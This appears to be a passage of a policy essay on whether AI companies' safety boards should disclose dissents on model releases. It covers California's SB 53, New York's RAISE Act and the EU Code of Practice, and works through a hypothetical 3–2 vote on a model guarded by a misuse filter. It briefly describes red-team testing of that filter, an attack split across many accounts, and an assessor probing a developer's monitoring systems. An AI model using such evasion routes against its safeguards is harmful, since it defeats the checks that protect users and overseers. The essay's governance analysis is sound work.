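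Decisions are also fast, and launch dates move. A member who has to finish her dissent before release will write it in a hurry while colleagues wait, and by then the company may have been using the model internally for months. Anthropic already has a deadline that doesn't depend on a launch. It must publish an analysis within 30 days of determining that a model in internal use could pose significantly greater risks than those it has analysed publicly. A dissent rule could use the same deadline.

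### What the law already requires

California, New York and the European Union expect developers to explain how they manage severe risks, but none expressly requires a company to reveal that its reviewers disagreed.

The California State Legislature passed SB 53 in September 2025. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* follows it closely, and Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* describes the two laws' requirements for safety frameworks and transparency reports as identical. The strictest duties apply to companies with annual revenue above $500 million that train models using more than 10²⁶ operations. The EU's Code of Practice is voluntary. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that developers can show they comply with the EU's AI Act by using the Code or by other means.

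| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | Signed voluntarily; AI Act enforcement since August 2026 |
| Explaining decisions | A public framework covers internal governance and how the company reviews risk before deployment | The same | A report to the EU's AI Office describes how the company decided to go ahead |
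| Confidential papers for officials | Summaries of risks from internal use, normally every three months | The same | The full report on each model |
| Protection for staff who report dangers | Yes, for staff who work on severe risks | No section on this | Listed as one sign of a healthy risk culture |
| Duty to disclose dissent | None | None | None stated |

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) comes closest to requiring disclosure of split votes. The company's report must describe how it decided to proceed and whether outside evaluators influenced the decision. The Code doesn't mention votes, but a 3–2 vote would fit in that description. The AI Office receives the report unredacted, except where national security laws require redactions. The Code also gives "clear communication and challenge of decisions" as an example of good practice.

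In California and New York, a developer could legally bind itself to a dissent rule. Both states require large developers to follow their own published frameworks and can fine them if they don't. California's fines can reach $1 million per violation, and New York's limit rises to $3 million after the first violation. A company whose framework promised to publish every split vote would risk a fine if it hid one. It could drop the promise later, but it would have to publish the change and a justification within 30 days. Some companies will avoid making the promise for this reason. The laws may also not last. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) describes both as prime targets for a federal challenge.

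Both states also forbid materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they are reasonable and made in good faith. A company that said its reviewers all agreed, when two had objected, would take a serious legal risk. It would probably be safe if it said only that it believed the safeguards were sufficient, because its chief executive might reasonably believe this after hearing the objections.

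SB 53 gives the strongest protection to staff. When an employee who works on severe risks reports a "specific and substantial danger" to the state attorney general, a federal authority or a manager, the developer may not punish her for it. The danger must come from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as a risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. If an employee shows that her report contributed to her dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway.

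SB 53 may not protect an ordinary dissent. A member who writes that a test was too narrow hasn't said that anybody is in danger, so the law gives a nervous dissenter a reason to make a stronger claim than she otherwise would. The law also doesn't protect disclosures to journalists or outside evaluators, and legislators dropped contractors from the protections while amending the bill, according to a California State Assembly analysis. In *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, Luskin (2025) welcomes the secure channel for staff but finds the protections inadequate.

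### Why lawyers may not want dissents in writing

In an American lawsuit, each side can usually demand the other's relevant internal documents. If criminals used a model to shut down a hospital, the patients' lawyers would look first for a memo warning that the safeguards would fail. California allows punitive damages against a company that consciously disregards people's safety, so evidence that it knew of a danger can greatly increase what it pays. The Ford Pinto's fuel tank caught fire in rear-end collisions. In 1978 a California jury heard that managers knew about the defect from crash tests and awarded $125 million in punitive damages against Ford, which the judge reduced to $3.5 million.

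Investors might also sue, arguing that the company's public statements about safety had misled them. The US Supreme Court considered something close to a split vote in its 2015 *Omnicare* ruling, which concerned opinions stated in a share offering. The Court imagined a company that says it believes it is obeying the law, without mentioning that one junior lawyer had doubts and six senior colleagues had none. It said this omission wouldn't make the statement misleading, even if the junior lawyer turned out to be right. It is much harder to predict how a court would treat a 3–2 vote among senior experts.

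Companies can reasonably ask board members to write carefully, but legal risk is a poor reason to ban written dissents. A file is most damaging when it contains an objection and no answer. If it also shows that the company ran another test, or had a good reason not to, it may help prove that the company acted responsibly. Keeping dissents out of the file doesn't remove the legal risk, because members can still testify about what they said in the meeting.

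### One vote under six rules

An imaginary company has built a model that is very good at finding flaws in software, with a filter to stop it from helping criminals. Hired testers spent five days trying to get past the filter and failed. The company's safety board, made up of the heads of security, policy, product, biology and data centres, votes 3–2 to recommend release. The heads of security and policy vote against because the testers made each attempt within a single conversation, whereas a patient attacker could divide the work among many accounts. The chief executive accepts the recommendation.

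| Rule | The public learns | A regulator learns | A rival learns | An attacker learns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No disclosure | The company thinks the model is safe enough | The same, unless it asks for more | Nothing new | Nothing |
| Tally | The vote was close | That it should ask why | A fact its sales staff can use | That the model may have a weakness |
| Unsigned reasons | What the test left out | Which test to ask for | A gap to look for in its own tests | What to try first, unless someone edits the text |
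| Signed reasons | Also who objected, and what they know | Whom to interview | Whom to recruit | Whom to target for more information |
| Delayed release | The same, perhaps after the model is out of date | Too late to affect the launch | Less of commercial value | Little, if the company has fixed the filter |
| Confidential delivery | Nothing, unless the recipient speaks up | The full reasons, if it is a recipient | Nothing, unless someone leaks | Nothing, unless someone leaks |

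The best argument for publishing nothing is that the two members might not have objected if they had expected the public to find out. At the Federal Reserve, members challenged Greenspan less once they expected outsiders to read what they said. But the head of security has more to fear from her chief executive, who already knows how she voted, than from the public. Secrecy would also let the company call an attack unforeseeable if criminals got past the filter three months later by using many accounts, because nobody outside would know that two of its own experts had predicted it.

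A vote tally is easy to publish and gives attackers almost nothing, since they already assume that the filter has weaknesses. Critics can fairly object that "3–2" is alarming without being useful. A hospital choosing a model can't tell whether the two dissenting members feared a cyberattack or thought the user manual was unclear. The hospital could ask, but the company might refuse to answer. The tally is more useful to a regulator with the power to demand the reasons. It is also the easiest of these disclosures to manipulate, because the company only has to make the last vote unanimous.

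### Reasons, with and without names

Once the company publishes the reasons, outsiders can respond to the objection itself. A university team with permission to attack the filter could run the missing test within days, but so could a criminal. Suppose there are 20 plausible ways past the filter, only one works, and each takes a week to try. An attacker who tries them in random order will need 10.5 weeks on average, but only one week if the dissent describes the right one.

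Editing a dissent before publication can reduce the danger. For example, the published version could say, "One test did not cover a realistic method of attack." An attacker would still face all 20 options, but customers would learn that the disagreement was about testing. Because the company would be editing its own critics, the text should at least require the dissenters' approval, and an outsider should settle disputes about what is dangerous.

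Leaving out the names gives little protection on a five-member board. The objection concerns methods of attack, so most colleagues will guess that the head of security wrote it, which cuts the ten possible pairs of dissenters to four. If the head of product has spent the week promoting the launch, only three remain. A colleague who guesses at random among those three has a one-in-three chance of naming both dissenters, up from one in ten. Someone who knows their writing styles or saw them arguing will do better.

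Meta's Oversight Board, which rules on what people may post on Facebook and Instagram, shows that unsigned reasons can work in a larger group. Its rulings describe what "a minority" thought without naming anyone. The board had 22 members when *How to design an AI ethics board* (Schuett, Reuel and Carlier, 2023) compared several such bodies. Small panels prepare its rulings, and the public doesn't know who sits on each one. A safety board of five can't give its members this anonymity unless it draws them from a larger pool.

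Signatures help readers weigh objections, because a doubt about attackers is more credible from the head of security than from the head of data centres. A signature also makes it easier for rivals to recruit the dissenter. This is bad for the company but helps her, because an employee with other job offers has less reason to fear her chief executive. The main argument against requiring signatures is that some people with good objections would withhold them rather than sign. Fewer objections are lost if each dissenter can choose, though the head of policy may find it awkward to stay anonymous when the head of security signs.

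### Waiting until the company fixes the problem

Many computer security researchers who find a flaw in someone else's product tell the manufacturer privately, then publish after a deadline, often 90 days, whether or not the manufacturer has fixed it. A company could treat dissents the same way, publishing the full text once it has repaired the filter or withdrawn the model, or after 90 days at the latest. This would help attackers less than immediate publication and give the company a reason to act quickly.

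The rule works well in the hypothetical case because engineers can change a filter. It works badly when the developer has published the model's weights, since users can run old copies without the repair. It also doesn't suit a dissent about whether the model's benefits justify its risks, because there is nothing to repair and so no good reason to wait.

Delaying publication also creates a problem of trust, because a company might abandon the rule in the second month, after an embarrassing incident. The company can't easily go back on its promise if it has already given the dissent to an outsider who has permission to publish it on the due date.

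### Telling only directors, regulators or assessors

Confidential delivery lets the dissenters write frankly and include technical details. How much it achieves depends on what the recipient can do.

Directors can replace the chief executive, but they need to hear about the objection within days to affect the launch. SB 53 requires large developers to share reports from their anonymous internal channel with directors at least once a quarter. Quarterly reports would be too slow for this purpose. Directors also have a duty to the company and may own shares in it, so they aren't neutral judges of whether a profitable launch should wait.

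A regulator doesn't have the same financial interest, but its powers vary. The European Commission can demand information, demand access to a model, or have a model recalled. Under SB 53, California's Office of Emergency Services receives risk summaries and incident reports, but the law gives it no power to stop a release. Both states exempt the summaries of internal-use risks from public records laws, which should reassure a company that worries about leaks. Neither law clearly extends that exemption to a dissent that a company sends voluntarily.

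Embedded assessors are outside evaluators who work within a company with access similar to an employee's. Unlike directors and many regulators, they can run the missing test. Charnock and colleagues report that David Rein of METR spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new weaknesses. An assessor with that skill could spend a few days checking the head of security's objection, which might settle the argument before the launch.

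Assessors can also tell the public whether something important is missing, without revealing it. In early 2026 METR examined the risks from AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) says that, except where noted, the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions. An assessor could make a similar statement about dissents: "We read both dissents on this release, and one raises a serious concern that the public report leaves out." This would let readers know that they should press the company while revealing very little to attackers.

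The arrangement still requires the public to trust the assessor, who may hesitate to criticise a company that can end the arrangement. Anthropic's policy for its external reviewers addresses part of this problem. A reviewing organisation can't have a financial interest in Anthropic and shouldn't depend entirely on companies like Anthropic for its success, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve it. These are sensible conditions for anyone who receives dissents.

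Charnock and colleagues recommend combining the two approaches more generally, giving the public summaries and giving regulators and trusted third parties the sensitive details. Their examples of what a company should disclose about governance include prohibited uses and who has access to a model, but not disagreements among staff. Their proposal could easily include the number of dissents in the public summary and the dissents themselves in the confidential papers.

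### Findings of fact and judgments of risk

The board's 3–2 vote combines two questions. Members may disagree about whether an attacker with many accounts could get past the filter, and about whether the company should release the model even if one could. Separate votes might show that all five members expect such an attacker to succeed, but three think the model is too weak for that to matter. Customers would learn far more from those two results than from "3–2 for release".

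Threshold findings are mostly about facts, so the company can compare them with later evidence. They are much easier to check than release decisions because the company can keep testing a model's abilities even if it never releases the model. The board could publish each member's estimate, without names if necessary, and set a date for checking the estimates.

Suppose one member gives a 90% chance that a model has crossed a threshold, another gives 40%, and later tests show that it had. A common scoring method squares the difference between each estimate and 100%, so the first member gets a penalty of 0.1² = 0.01 and the second 0.6² = 0.36. One result proves little, but averages over a few dozen would begin to show who judges capabilities well. Members might also prepare more carefully if they knew their estimates would be scored.

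Some thresholds are harder to check than others. Anthropic's threshold for automated research is met if AI could replace its entire research staff at a competitive cost, or if AI progress has doubled in speed for reasons that plausibly include automation. Suppose a normal year's progress is equivalent to a ninefold increase in computing power. A year at double speed would then be equivalent to about an 81-fold increase (9 × 9), because two years' progress would happen in one. Researchers can measure such a speedup at least roughly, but it is much harder to establish how much of it was due to automation and how much to a larger staff.

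Members can also agree on every fact but disagree about what the threshold means. In July 2026 Anthropic clarified that steady progress doesn't cross this threshold, even if progress would have slowed sharply without AI tools. Before then, two members with identical forecasts might have voted differently. A member who dissents on a threshold finding should therefore say whether they dispute the evidence or the definition. The company can settle a dispute over the definition by rewriting the definition, and the public should know if it did so just before a model would have crossed the threshold.

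Release decisions depend much more on values. Anthropic's Risk Reports must explain whether the benefits of its models justify the risks. Two people can agree that a model has a 1% chance of causing a disaster and disagree about whether faster medical research is worth that risk. If no disaster follows, that doesn't show which of them was right. Scoring members on such decisions would be misleading, so published reasons are more useful than a track record. The person who made the decision should also sign it. A chief executive doesn't need the protection that a junior adviser does, and outsiders can't hold anyone responsible for a decision attributed only to "the company".

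For an advisory recommendation, the most important fact is whether the decision-maker followed it. In the invented case he did, so a tally and an edited summary of the objection could reasonably be enough for the public. If the board had voted 3–2 against release and he had released the model anyway, the company should publish the advice and his reasons on the day of release. Even a 90-day delay would hide the company's most important safety disagreement while people were deciding whether to use the model.

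### Unanimity on paper

Each of these rules gives a company that dislikes split votes a reason to prevent them. The chair could ask the head of security to withdraw her objection before the formal vote, or postpone the vote until she gives in. A published tally won't reveal this, because the formal vote really would be 5–0.

It would help if members recorded their views in secret ballots before the discussion and sent copies to an assessor, who would compare them with the final votes. If 12 of 20 first ballots were split and all 20 final votes were unanimous, the assessor should ask members why they changed their votes. There may be a good explanation, such as an extra test that resolved the objection. But if members say they were tired of arguing or worried about their jobs, the public shouldn't treat those unanimous votes as evidence of safety.

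Another way to avoid dissent is to appoint people who already agree. This is harder to detect, since the members may be sincere when they vote together. Such a board would also lose much of the benefit of having five members.

Schuett and colleagues suggest that a board would be more independent if it chose its own new members after the first appointments. They also suggest that the company should need a special majority and a special reason to remove a member, and should never remove someone because of a decision that person made. They admit that few companies will want to give up this much control over an external board, and that senior management can disband an internal one whenever it likes. A board that chooses its own members may also come to think alike, because people often prefer colleagues who share their views.

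Schuett and colleagues also consider boards with binding powers. Under one option, the company's directors could override a board's decision only with a majority at least as large as the board's. Directors could then reverse a 3–2 decision with 60% of their votes, but would have to be unanimous to reverse a 5–0 decision. The rule is reasonable if unanimity reflects strong evidence, but it gives board members another reason to hide their disagreements.

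### Making the rule work

The board should vote simultaneously and in writing, since the Food and Drug Administration's experience suggests that voting in turn produces false agreement. The ballot should include space for a short reason and for what would change the member's mind. If the head of security wrote, "I would support release if testers failed with 50 accounts working together for a week," the chief executive would know which test to order.

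He should have to answer briefly before release and fully within 30 days, and the dissenters should be able to add a sentence saying whether the answer deals with their objection. At companies that have signed the EU Code, the dissent could also prompt a review after release. Their reports must list foreseeable conditions under which the argument for safety would no longer hold, and they must update a report if they have reasonable grounds to think that argument is seriously undermined. If the company listed "someone gets past the filter using many accounts" as a condition, the minority's prediction coming true would trigger a review.

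Board members who write ordinary dissents need protection from retaliation, since SB 53 may not cover them. The company could promise that a recorded dissent will never count against a member's pay, promotion or reappointment. If it removes a member within a year of her dissent, it should have to give its reasons to the directors and an embedded assessor, and she could keep the shares she would have received for the rest of her term. A single, longer term would also help, for the reasons behind the judicial trilemma. Complaints about how the company treats dissenters need to go to someone independent. Transformer points out that OpenAI's whistleblower channels ran through its legal team, which would also have to defend the company.

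Outsiders need a way to tell whether anyone is using the procedure. Karl Koch of the AI Whistleblowing Initiative, a group that campaigns for better reporting channels, wants companies to publish statistics on how often staff use those channels and what happens afterwards. A company could publish similar figures on dissents each year: "Members recorded nine dissents on 24 decisions. We changed our plans in response to four, and answered the other five in writing." Yearly totals are much harder to trace to individuals than a dissent on a single release, and if the total stayed at zero for years, directors would have a reason to ask members privately why nobody objects.
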